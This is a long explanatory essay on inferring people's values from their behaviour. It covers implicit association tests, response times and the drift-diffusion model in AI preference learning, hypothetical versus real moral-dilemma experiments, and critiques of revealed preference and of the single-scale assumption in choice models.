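*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* shows that IATs can improve predictions when they closely match the outcome. White Americans read about a Black woman who was suing a company for discriminating against her because of her natural hairstyle. A race IAT and a hair IAT each helped predict how much they said they supported her, even after the researchers controlled for the other IAT and for answers to direct questions. The samples were more than ten times larger than is usual in the field. However, the study measured only expressed support, which required no sacrifice from participants.

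### What a score might reflect

The most ambitious interpretation is that an IAT uncovers an attitude the person does not know she has. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* applies the test to scientists' attitudes to such practices. It relies on an early definition by Greenwald and Banaji, in which implicit associations are "traces of past experience" that people either cannot identify or misidentify. On this view, the shopper's D score might reveal her attitude to cages, while her answer to the pollster reveals only the part of it she is aware of.

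In *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, Nosek compared people's implicit scores with their stated answers for 57 pairs of things and found an average correlation of 0.36. Noise explains some of the difference between them. If the retest figures of 0.54 and 0.75 applied to Nosek's measures, the highest correlation he could have observed would be √(0.54 × 0.75) = 0.64, even if both measured the same attitude. Noise alone would therefore not explain a correlation as low as 0.36. A second, hidden attitude is one possible explanation for the rest, but there are others. For example, people who are good at switching between tasks may get smaller implicit scores whatever the test is about.

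Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that there is no good evidence for a second, implicit attitude. He used statistical models that combine several measures of each kind and separate what they share from the error specific to each method. He found no sign that IATs measure anything distinctively implicit. Several researchers defended the test, but he thinks their replies fail. The hair study argues against critics like him that its IATs could not have added to the prediction if they had measured the same thing as the direct questions.

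If using the IAT alongside a questionnaire improves predictions of behaviour, that is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't establish that a person has two attitudes. Suppose she has only one, and both tests measure it with some error. Using both will still usually predict her behaviour better than using either alone, just as two imprecise thermometers give a better estimate of the temperature than one.

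Scores may instead reflect associations from the surrounding culture, which a person can know well and still reject. Cameron and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking students to name acts they personally believed were wrong and using those as the yellow words. U was 0.28 for these acts and 0.27 for the standard list. But the most common choices were murder, rape, cheating and lying, which nearly everyone condemns, so the experiment could not separate personal conviction from common opinion. A better test would use acts on which a person disagrees with the people who brought her up. If people learn aversions from punishment, her scores should often match her upbringing rather than her own view.

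Scores may also depend on the situation. The review of behaviour analysis treats implicit bias as a way of responding that varies with context and is shaped by a person's history, and rejects the idea that a hidden mental object lies behind it. The retest correlation of 0.54 fits this view fairly well. It is low enough that the mood and setting of the day could affect scores, but too high for them to be the only influences.

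On any of these interpretations, the scores can reflect reasoning. If an IAT recorded only which things people had encountered together, crime victims would get negative scores, because they appear in stories about terrible events. Kurdi, Krosch and Ferguson (2020), in *Implicit Evaluations of Perpetrators and Victims Reflect High-Level Reasoning*, found that scores for victims became more positive. Scores for perpetrators reflected what they had intended, even when no harm resulted. *Implicit evaluations of moral agents reflect intent and outcome* describes two IAT studies on the same theme, with 826 participants in total. Implicit scores can therefore reflect fairly subtle moral judgments, but if a score depends on working out what someone meant to do, it doesn't show what the test-taker felt before thinking.

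A D score of 0.5 would be a reason to ask the shopper more about cages, but not to overrule her answers. The same response times would fit either of two explanations she might give: that she recognises the reaction as her own and it has bothered her for years, or that she grew up near a farm that smelled.

### Response time as a measure of strength

Response time can also supplement a stated answer by suggesting how strong the preference is. If someone chooses between two charities instantly, she probably prefers one by a wide margin, and if she hesitates, she probably values them almost equally. Psychologists make this idea precise with the drift-diffusion model.

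In the model, a person deciding between options A and B keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. The total moves up and down at random but drifts on average towards the option she prefers, at a rate v that represents the strength of her preference. When it reaches a boundary at +a she chooses A, and when it reaches −a she chooses B. A cautious person has a larger a, so she waits for more evidence. The probability that she chooses A and her average decision time are:

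P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula alone is the Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers commonly use to learn from people's choices between pairs. The second adds response times. The table shows what the formulas predict for a = 1, in the model's own units of time. Its last column shows how many times more comparisons a researcher would need to estimate v equally precisely without response times, calculated using formulas from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

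| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses A | Mean time | Comparisons needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 times as many |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 7 times as many |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 times as many |

Someone with a weak preference (v = 0.5) chooses B about a quarter of the time, so a researcher can tell from her choices alone that the options are close for her, and her response times add little. Someone with v = 2 or v = 3 almost always chooses A. Over 20 comparisons, a person with v = 2 has about a 70% chance of choosing A every time, and a person with v = 3 has about a 95% chance. A researcher who saw either person choose A all 20 times could hardly tell from the choices which one it was, but their average response times differ by nearly a third.

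Together, the two formulas imply that if the researcher codes each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v / a. For v = 2 in the table, the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482, so the ratio is 2.

In the drift-diffusion model, a slow moral judgment is a sign that the options are nearly balanced for the person, whereas Greene's team took it as a sign that she was reasoning her way past an aversion. The people choosing between kidney patients changed their answers more often when they took longer, as the model predicts. But a person may also be slow because she is careful. Someone with v = 1 and a = 1 and someone with v = 0.5 and a = 2 both choose A 88% of the time, but the second takes four times as long on average. Response times alone do not show whether she cares less or is just more cautious, so they are safer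 for comparing preferences within one person than between people.

### Adding response times to AI training data

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons usually record which answer a person preferred and ignore how long the choice took. Since 2024, several papers have proposed using response times too. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly everything it recommends. The skips alone reveal little about their tastes, but a customer who skips a tent after two seconds is probably more interested in it than in the golf clubs she skipped immediately.

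The paper tests an algorithm that asks a person a series of questions within a limited time and then tries to identify her favourite option. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets and ran simulations with the fitted models. The algorithm identified the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. The simulations were based on human choices, but the algorithm was not tested on people answering live, and the simulations probably favour a method that assumes the same model. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention wanders.

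Sawarni and colleagues apply the idea to reward models, which developers train on human comparisons so that they can score an AI system's outputs. Fitting the formula v = average choice / average time directly has a drawback, because any mistake in the estimated average time for a question leads to a mistake in the estimated preference. They correct for this as follows. Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the time the person took, t is the estimated average time for that question, r is the strength of preference they want to find, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of it. They choose r to minimise the average of

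(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

If the rough estimate is right (r₀ = r), the terms containing t cancel and leave (Y − rT)². If r₀ and t are both slightly wrong, the two errors multiply, so their combined effect is small. Sawarni and colleagues report that this method consistently worked better than learning from choices alone in tests on artificial and partly artificial data, including choices between images.

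*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a signal of preference strength for reward models, and cites work in economics in which response times improved predictions of choices not used to fit the model. Response times are harder to interpret for written answers, because a person comparing two long chatbot replies spends most of her time reading. Sawarni and colleagues treat this reading time as known, but acknowledge that it may depend on the text. If developers did not subtract it, they would mistake long reading times for weak preferences.

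They also assume that everyone shares the same preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* drops this assumption.

In the 2026 paper, each labeller has her own v, and the goal is to estimate the average v even though each person may answer only once.

Choices alone can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 75% of labellers slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and 25% strongly prefer answer B (v = −2), all with a = 1. The average preference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, which favours B. But about 55% of the choices will be for A, so a model trained on the choices would learn to favour A. The times give some evidence of the stronger preference for B, since choices of B take about a quarter less time on average than choices of A. But dividing the average choice by the average time gives +0.13, which still favours A, so the researcher has to look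 at how choices and times vary together across people.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses the related problem of adapting a model to a new kind of person from a few examples of her choices. The paper proves that choices alone are not always enough, and that adding response times removes this obstacle in theory. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that everyone decides with equal caution.

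That last assumption matters a lot when a developer averages over people. A labeller who clicks quickly because she is paid by the task would appear to have strong convictions, while a conscientious one who reads everything twice would appear nearly indifferent, so the average would move towards the first labeller's answers. Even with perfect measurement, averaging strengths gives more influence to people who feel strongly. Whether they should have that influence is a moral question, and it can't be settled by measuring response times.

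## How moral answers compare with real choices

Someone who says she would push the stranger off the footbridge knows that nobody will die as a result. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worry that sacrificial dilemmas lack realism, so people's answers may not generalize to other moral situations. Researchers can test this by giving one group an imaginary choice and another group the same choice with real consequences, or by comparing the same people's answers with their later choices.

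The two designs measure different things. Suppose that people who say they would give £20 to a charity actually give £10, and people who say £10 give £5. Their answers are double what they give, but still predict perfectly who will give more. Average answers can also match average conduct even when individual answers predict nothing, because the people who do more than they said offset those who do less.

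### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would give up money to spare another person pain. Participants in the real version received a £20 note and met a second volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to that person. Spending the full £1 stopped the shock, and spending nothing allowed the strongest one. After each decision, they watched a prerecorded video, which they believed was live, of the other person's hand reacting to the shock. At the end, they pressed a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number from one to ten, so someone who spent nothing might leave with £200.

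The 20 people who faced this choice kept £12.52 on average, while 26 people who only read about it said they would keep £1.53. Everyone who faced the real choice kept some money, compared with 7% of those who imagined it. The researchers asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected the opposite, that participants would treat the other person better when the shocks were real.

The two groups were small and did not face quite the same choice. The real group made 20 decisions and could compromise on each. The other group answered a single question about whether they would spend the £20 to protect the other volunteer or keep it at that person's expense. The published average and standard deviation match 24 people giving up everything and two keeping everything, so this group apparently treated it as a yes-or-no question. The real group had also signed up for what they thought was a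 study of economic decisions.

The people in the real group still seem to have cared about the pain the shocks caused the other person, but much less than the written answers would suggest. They gave up £7.48 on average, which the final multiplication could have turned into £75.

Economists call this kind of gap hypothetical bias. It is a particular problem in contingent valuation studies, where economists ask people what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as a clean lake, and have no purchases to check the answers against. They usually worry that people exaggerate. In the shock experiment, people who imagined the choice said they would pay £18.47 to protect the other volunteer, about two and a half times what people actually paid.

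It might seem reasonable to divide all such answers by two and a half, but FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study suggests that no fixed correction would work. They ran three more versions in which the money and the shocks were imaginary:

| Version | Participants | What they experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 63 | Read a fuller description of the choice |
| Round by round | 18 | Made all 20 decisions on a computer |
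| Near-real | 15 | Also met the other volunteer and felt a sample shock |

The amount people kept rose with each step from the short text to the near-real version. It was about the same in the near-real version as in the real experiment, although with groups this small the researchers could have missed a difference of two or three pounds.

FeldmanHall and colleagues explained their first result partly by the temptation of real money. The second study makes that explanation less convincing, because people kept about as much when the money was imaginary. The short text may have given people too little detail to imagine the situation well. Or two effects may have cancelled out in the near-real version, since imaginary money is less tempting but imaginary shocks also cause less guilt. A version with real shocks and imaginary money would help separate these explanations.

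### One mouse or five

A sacrificial dilemma offers no personal gain, so it tests whether real consequences change people's choices even without a selfish motive. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged one in a laboratory at Ghent University. Each student saw two wired cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, and the researchers told the students so immediately afterwards.

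Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. The other 83 students only read a description, and 66% of them said they would press it. Real choices were more utilitarian than hypothetical ones. This result does not fit well with Greene's early theory, which associated emotion with the deontological answer, because a real cage should arouse more emotion than a description of one.

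Virtual-reality experiments have had similar results. Bostyn and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more utilitarian responses to a trolley dilemma in virtual reality than to a written one. But nobody is in danger in virtual reality, so these studies test the effect of a more vivid presentation, and some people may treat the scene as a game.

The students also rated ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas on a five-point scale. Among those who only imagined the mice, each extra point of approval for the utilitarian options multiplied the odds of saying "press" by 2.14, enough to raise the proportion from the average of 66% to about 81%. Among those who faced the cages, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing by only 1.35, enough to raise the proportion from 84% to about 88%, and this effect could easily be due to chance.

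Students who approved more strongly of utilitarian options pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Psychopathy scores correlated with utilitarian answers on the ten dilemmas but did not predict whether students pressed the button. Bostyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the real utilitarian choices came from concern for the mice rather than a lack of empathy.

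It is unclear how many students believed the shocks were real. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure none would come. Only 12 had been certain, most had felt very uncomfortable, and the results were similar without the sceptics. A student who thinks there is a 45% chance of hurting an animal still faces a moral choice, but not quite the one in the written version, where the shock was certain.

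### The objections of 2019

The mouse experiment drew four published replies. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected to the claim that answers predicted imaginary choices but not real ones, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was well within the range expected by chance.

In their response, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment had too few participants for this test. They still thought that answers to dilemmas probably predict imaginary choices better than real ones, but they calculated that the data made this only about one and a half times as credible as no difference. The design also made that result more likely, because the students who only read about the mice apparently rated the ten dilemmas in the same session, while those who faced the cages had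 rated them one or two weeks earlier. Since people's answers to dilemmas change somewhat over a week, the earlier ratings should predict less well even if real stakes make no difference.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the students' separate ratings of the utilitarian and deontological options in each dilemma, subtracting one from the other to get a relative preference. This preference predicted real choices a little better (odds ratio 1.56 per point, p = 0.077). They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence for a link and no evidence against one. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. This objection to the measure is reasonable, but it does not show that answers and real choices are unrelated.

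Plunkett and Greene also think critics misunderstand what trolley dilemmas are for. A visual illusion can reveal how sight works without showing whose eyesight is sharpest. In the same way, they argue, the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases reveals processes that healthy people share, and would do so even if everybody gave the same answers. On this view, the dilemmas are useful for studying the mind but less useful for finding out what a particular person values.

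In a third reply, Białek and colleagues pointed out that few people ever face such a choice, but many judge those who do. Bostyn and Roets mostly agreed. How people think about hypothetical cases affects whom they trust, whatever they would do themselves.

### Meals for orphans

In the fourth reply, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that the students who read about the mice had predicted their own behaviour ("Would you press the button?") rather than judged what was right, a difference in wording that affects answers. They also described an earlier experiment of their own with the opposite result, in which participants could click a switch to save meals for five children in a Ugandan orphanage, but one other child would lose a meal.

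| Choice | Imagined | Real | Real choices were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep money while someone else is shocked | £1.53 of £20 kept | £12.52 kept | More selfish |
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% | More utilitarian |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% | Less utilitarian |
| The same choice (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% | Less utilitarian |

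Making a choice real therefore has no single effect. Real consequences made people more willing to press the button but less willing to click the switch. They also do not always make people more selfish, since participants could not profit from the choices about mice or meals.

Bostyn and Roets think the mice and the meals are too different to compare directly. The experiment provided the meals, so the orphanage gained food whatever a participant chose. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effects weeks later, while the mice were in the room. These differences might explain why the results diverge, but nobody has varied them one at a time to find out.

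Colman and colleagues have a stronger point about deception. Participants in their experiment made a choice that the researchers would carry out, so the experiment didn't need to deceive anyone. People who have taken part in deceptive experiments can remain suspicious for months, and students may have heard about Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which the shocks were fake. Bostyn and Roets reply that what matters is whether a particular set-up is believable, and that they asked their students about this. The students' average answer of 55% is consistent with both views.

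In a later version of the meals experiment, Gold, Pulford and Colman collected both moral judgments and real choices. Some participants could click a switch to save the five meals, while others had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge dilemma. More people judged the action permissible with the switch than with the photograph, but what people did in the two cases did not differ significantly. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did. The switch and footbridge cases may therefore differ more in how people judge them than in how people act, although dragging a photograph is milder than pushing a stranger off a bridge.

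### Real shocks for real people

Bostyn and a larger team later replaced the mice with people, and this time the shocks were real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports their two studies, which had 794 participants. Each participant met three people who had agreed to receive shocks. Two of them would get a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. According to Bostyn's essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants did this by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder.

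Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas. One was a standard trolley case, and another was about whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the attack would also hit a nearby kindergarten. According to the paper's abstract, these answers "moderately" predicted what people did in the laboratory, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. Either way, knowing someone's answers would help a researcher guess their choice, but the guess would still often be wrong.

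After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third made the opposite choice, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Adding up the shocks over both rounds shows what they achieved:

| Participant's choices | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects both times | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirects once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
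| Never redirects | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Participants who switched between rounds accepted one more shock than necessary so that nobody had to suffer twice. Researchers could not detect this concern for fairness from a single dilemma. They would classify such a participant as utilitarian if they saw only the round in which she redirected the shock, and as deontological if they saw only the other. These participants were responding to what had happened in the first round, whereas people who changed their verdicts in the week-apart study had no apparent reason to.

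Bostyn adds that people's first choice did not predict their second. This is compatible with two thirds making the same choice twice. If 79% of people redirected the shock in each round and their two choices were unrelated, only a third would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33).

The participants' explanations give another reason not to infer values directly from choices. Some mentioned the total amount of pain or a refusal to hurt anyone. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate because they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. One felt that the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the two at least had each other. A participant who lets the pair be shocked for that reason makes the "deontological" choice without following a rule against harming.

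The researchers varied participants' physical distance from the people at risk in one study and the sex of those people in the other, but neither had a significant effect on choices. The use of willing volunteers probably had more influence, because redirecting a shock to somebody who signed up for it is easier to justify than redirecting a trolley towards a passer-by. In their earlier paper on the mice, Bostyn and colleagues had ruled out human victims because people who had agreed to be hurt would undermine a basic premise of the dilemma. The later experiment used human volunteers despite this drawback.

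### Answers from years earlier

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, followed up with 301 online participants who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. This time they saw bags of money on the tracks instead of people, and each bag was a $1 bonus belonging to another participant. They made 15 choices with different numbers of bags on each track, and Dickinson carried out some of these choices.

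People whose old answers had been consistently utilitarian were about 13 percentage points more likely to save the larger number of bonuses in every scenario where the numbers differed. After such a long interval, that is good evidence that hypothetical answers capture something lasting. But in some of these scenarios one track was empty, so nobody had to lose a bonus. Someone who let the trolley destroy five bonuses in that case may have been inattentive rather than following a moral rule. Careless people are probably careless in both studies, which could explain part of the difference.

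The more relevant test includes only scenarios with bags on both tracks but more on one than the other. There the difference was about seven points and only marginally significant. About 87% of participants made the utilitarian choice in all of these scenarios, which left little variation to predict. The small stakes may partly explain this, since the harm was losing a dollar rather than being hit by a trolley.

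Research outside sacrificial dilemmas gives more reason to trust hypothetical answers. Evans and Brandt cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of altruism reliably predicted how people behaved in social dilemmas, whether the stakes were real or imaginary. They also cite studies of risk and of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, where similar processes seem to guide real and hypothetical decisions. Hypothetical answers can reasonably predict which people will be more generous even when they poorly predict how generous those people will be.

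### Votes and purchases

The gap between votes for hen welfare and purchases of cage-free eggs is a different kind of comparison, because both are choices people make outside laboratories and surveys. But California's vote figure is a share of voters, while its purchase figure is a share of eggs, so a family that eats three dozen eggs a week affects the purchase figure far more than someone who eats two. People also eat many eggs in cakes and restaurant meals, without reading a carton.

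The snack experiment removed most of these complications and still found a large gap. The public-good explanation can account for it. Suppose that cage-free eggs cost a shopper an extra $50 a year and that her household's eggs come from two hens. If getting a hen out of a cage is worth $5 a year to her, buying cage-free eggs is worth $10 but costs $50, so she buys the cheaper ones. A ban on cages would cost her the same $50 but free millions of hens. Even if her concern does not grow in proportion to their number, she would vote for the ban as long as freeing them all was worth a little over $50 a year to her.

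Her vote is also unlikely to affect her grocery bill, because a single ballot almost never decides a statewide election. If she has one chance in a million of casting the deciding vote, voting yes adds an expected $0.00005 a year to that bill. She can therefore vote to express disapproval of cages without seriously considering whether she would accept the higher prices. In that respect her vote resembles a hypothetical answer, even though the election has real consequences.

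These two explanations imply different values, though her vote and her purchases would be the same under both. Under the first, she would willingly pay $50 as long as everyone else had to pay too. Under the second, she might be annoyed to discover what the ban costs her.

### Sincere answers and different choices

These experiments do not establish that people say one thing and do another. FeldmanHall's shock experiment and the original mouse experiment compared different groups, so neither could show that anyone acted against their own stated answer. In the later studies the same people gave answers and made choices, but the hypothetical cases involved bombs, trolleys and deaths, while the real ones involved brief pain or small sums of money. Someone who would not kill one person to save five might sincerely see no objection to destroying one dollar to save five.

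When the same person's answer and choice conflict, temptation is one possible reason. She may intend to spend the £20 on protecting the other volunteer, then find the money hard to give up once she has it. If so, she is likely to regret keeping it, and she might welcome a chance to commit the money in advance.

Cost can produce the same behaviour without any weakness of will. When she said that she would spend the money, she may have considered only whether stopping the pain was good. Faced with 20 separate decisions, she has to decide how much stopping it is worth to her, and she may accept a milder shock at half the price. She would not regret this, and she could have given the same answer beforehand if asked a better question.

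People may also lack information about how a situation will feel. Colman and colleagues point to research on the "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect what they want. People can also overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. Colman and colleagues suggest that this could explain both why people in FeldmanHall's experiment promised to pay more than others paid, and why students found shocking a mouse less hard than they had expected. In the near-real version of the money experiment, people's answers came close to real conduct once they had met the other person and felt a shock, which supports the idea that experience matters.

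Some answers are probably insincere. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may display their virtue more through hypothetical answers than through real actions, but the evidence for this is thin. FeldmanHall's team asked 15 of the people who faced the real choice whether they had felt watched, and found no significant link between feeling watched and how much money they kept. That shows little about the people who answered on paper, and a test with only 15 people could have missed a fairly strong effect.

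A researcher could test some of these explanations by offering the shopper an agreement to pay the extra $50 a year only if a million other households do the same. If she signs, she probably buys the cheap eggs because acting alone achieves so little. If she refuses, the hens may be worth less than $50 a year to her, or she may not trust the other households to pay.

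## How values are inferred from choices

If the shopper refuses to sign that agreement, her refusal has at least two explanations, and another year of her receipts might not help anyone choose between them. Economists and AI developers still infer people's values from their choices. This requires an assumption about how values lead to choices, and a wrong assumption can mislead them even with a perfect record of the shopper's behaviour.

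### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists could stop referring to mental states. On this definition, a shopper who takes caged eggs when she could have had cage-free ones prefers caged eggs, and there is no further question about what she really wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach highly influential in its time, but economists have largely not adopted his definition. Most now seem to treat a preference as a mental state and a choice as only evidence of it.

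The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the strict definition makes people look self-interested whatever they do. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he explains that economists who use it say a person prefers whatever she chooses, then define her utility as a number that represents those preferences. If her choices are consistent, she therefore counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist or a "raving altruist".

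Sen contrasts self-interest with two other motives, sympathy and commitment. Suppose the shopper starts buying cage-free eggs. If she thinks they taste better, she is acting from self-interest. If the thought of caged hens upsets her and she buys them partly to feel better, she is acting from sympathy. If she expects to be no happier and somewhat poorer, but thinks it is wrong to pay for cages, she is acting from commitment. Her receipts would be the same in all three cases, but her later behaviour might differ. Someone moved only by sympathy might go back to the cheap carton once she stopped seeing photographs of cages, while someone moved by commitment would have no reason to.

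Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that the revealed-preference approach assumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what a person wants, such as asking her. He argued that it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which her own welfare may be only one.

Defenders of the approach can reply that it makes a testable claim, since people's choices could be inconsistent. To be consistent, someone who chooses one option over another should not reverse that choice when both are available again. Sen accepts that this gives the theory some content, but he doubts that anyone can easily test it in daily life. A person who buys apples on Monday and pears on Tuesday may be inconsistent, but she may also like variety or have changed her mind.

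In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses his example of a guest who is offered a basket of fruit. If the basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If it holds two, she takes one. Her choices look contradictory to an observer who doesn't know her reason, because she turns down an apple in one case and takes one in the other.

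At the end of *Rational Fools*, Sen proposes replacing a single ranking of options with a richer structure that includes "meta-rankings", or rankings of rankings. The shopper might have one ranking of cartons by price and another by how the hens live. She might act on the first while wishing she were someone who acted on the second, and her purchases would show only the first.

### The noisy-choice model

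Real choices are not perfectly consistent, as the repeated kidney questions showed, so researchers usually work with a model that allows for error. The standard version for two options is the Bradley–Terry model again, this time written in terms of values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the values of the two options to the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If β is very large, she almost always takes the option she values more. To work backwards from choices to values, a researcher rearranges the formula:

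β(u_A − u_B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a shop sells caged, barn and free-range eggs, and β = 1. When only caged and barn eggs are in stock, a shopper buys caged in 73% of weeks. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, caged eggs are worth 1 unit more to her than barn eggs. When only barn and free-range eggs are in stock, she buys barn in 73% of weeks, so barn eggs are worth 1 unit more to her than free-range. Caged eggs are therefore worth 2 units more than free-range, and the formula predicts she will choose caged over free-range 88% of the time.

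That prediction depends on the assumption that a single scale of value underlies all her choices. But she may ignore the hens when two cartons differ only slightly and think about them when the contrast is stark. If so, she might choose free-range over caged half the time. No three numbers on one scale would fit all of these choices, and a researcher who tried to fit them would treat some of her concern for hens as noise.

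The model also assumes that errors are random, meaning that they make her choices less predictable without favouring either option. Suppose she values cage-free eggs 2 units more than caged ones, and so buys them 88% of the time when she pays attention. In six weeks out of ten, however, she is in a hurry and picks up her usual caged carton, so she buys cage-free eggs in only 35% of weeks (0.4 × 0.88). A researcher who applied the formula would get ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62 and wrongly conclude that she prefers caged eggs. Collecting more receipts would increase the researcher's confidence in this conclusion without correcting it.

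*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Values without a common scale

Flanigan and Si (2026) examine the single-scale assumption in more detail in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. To learn how people want an automated rule to behave, for example when it allocates kidneys, researchers usually ask them to compare two options at a time, and often require them to pick one. Instead of a single scale, Flanigan and Si assume that a person may have several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible rules, and that she may not be able to combine these into one ranking.

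Some priorities apply to a decision rule as a whole, so no single case can show whether the rule satisfies them. Suppose someone wants a kidney programme to treat men and women equally overall. A researcher shows her 100 pairs of patients, each a man and a woman who are otherwise evenly matched. She has no reason to prefer either patient in any one pair, so she picks the man about half the time, and the fitted model gives sex a weight of zero. The model therefore scores a rule that gives all 100 kidneys to men the same as one that gives 50 to each sex, although she would find the first rule outrageous. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of this kind cannot reveal the strongest of these priorities, even to a researcher who knows in advance that people may have them.

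They also point out that such priorities can make consistent people look inconsistent. For example, a researcher who fitted the noisy-choice model to the experiment with real shocks would count it as error when people switched their choices between rounds to be fair.

The other problem is that people can fail to choose for very different reasons. Flanigan and Si compare a trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag with one that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. Nothing important is at stake in the first case, while two strong priorities conflict in the second. If people choose each option half the time in both cases, the noisy-choice model represents the two cases identically, with u_A = u_B.

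A small change to the options would show the difference. If someone taped a coin to the sandwich, most people would save the sandwich. Adding one more stranger to the 1,000 would not help a person torn between them and her mother. In the noisy-choice model, however, any small addition to one of two equally valued options should tip the choice.

Flanigan and Si prove that the noisy-choice model is a special case of theirs, in which each case can be judged separately and every conflict reduces to a difference between two scores. They suggest keeping comparisons but letting people say when they are undecided. In their simulations, a learning algorithm needed considerably fewer questions when simulated respondents could do this. When they had to choose and resolved their indecision in ways the algorithm did not expect, it lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a modest amount on others.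 Real people, however, might say they are undecided just to avoid an unpleasant question.

### One purchase, three explanations

Even if a person has only one scale of value, her choices may not reveal it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish a person's reward function from what they call her planner. The reward function is how much each action is worth to her in each situation. The planner is how she gets from those values to an action, including all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

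Suppose the shopper always buys caged eggs when she could buy cage-free ones. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Value of caged eggs | Value of cage-free eggs | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values most |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option she values least |
| Without values | 0 | 0 | Takes the caged eggs, whatever they are worth to her |

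Watching her in more situations would not show which explanation is right. Suppose she switches to cage-free eggs whenever the caged ones cost more than $6. The rational explanation can assign 1 to whichever carton she takes at each price, the perverse explanation can assign −1 to it, and the third can describe a person who mechanically switches at $6. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, any set of values is compatible with her behaviour, because one can describe a way of deciding that leads from those values to what she does.

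This matters to anyone who has to act for her. An assistant that doesn't know which eggs she wants could toss a coin. Whichever carton she prefers, it would lose on average half the difference in value between the two, and any other policy could do worse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to more complicated settings: for any policy, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

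The receipts alone can't rule out the second and third explanations. An observer who rejects them as absurd, because nobody shops by looking for what she likes least, is relying on a belief about people that came from elsewhere. Less extreme versions are plausible. The hurried shopper chooses sensibly most of the time but goes wrong in one particular way, and the smoker may do the same.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

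When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. This is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

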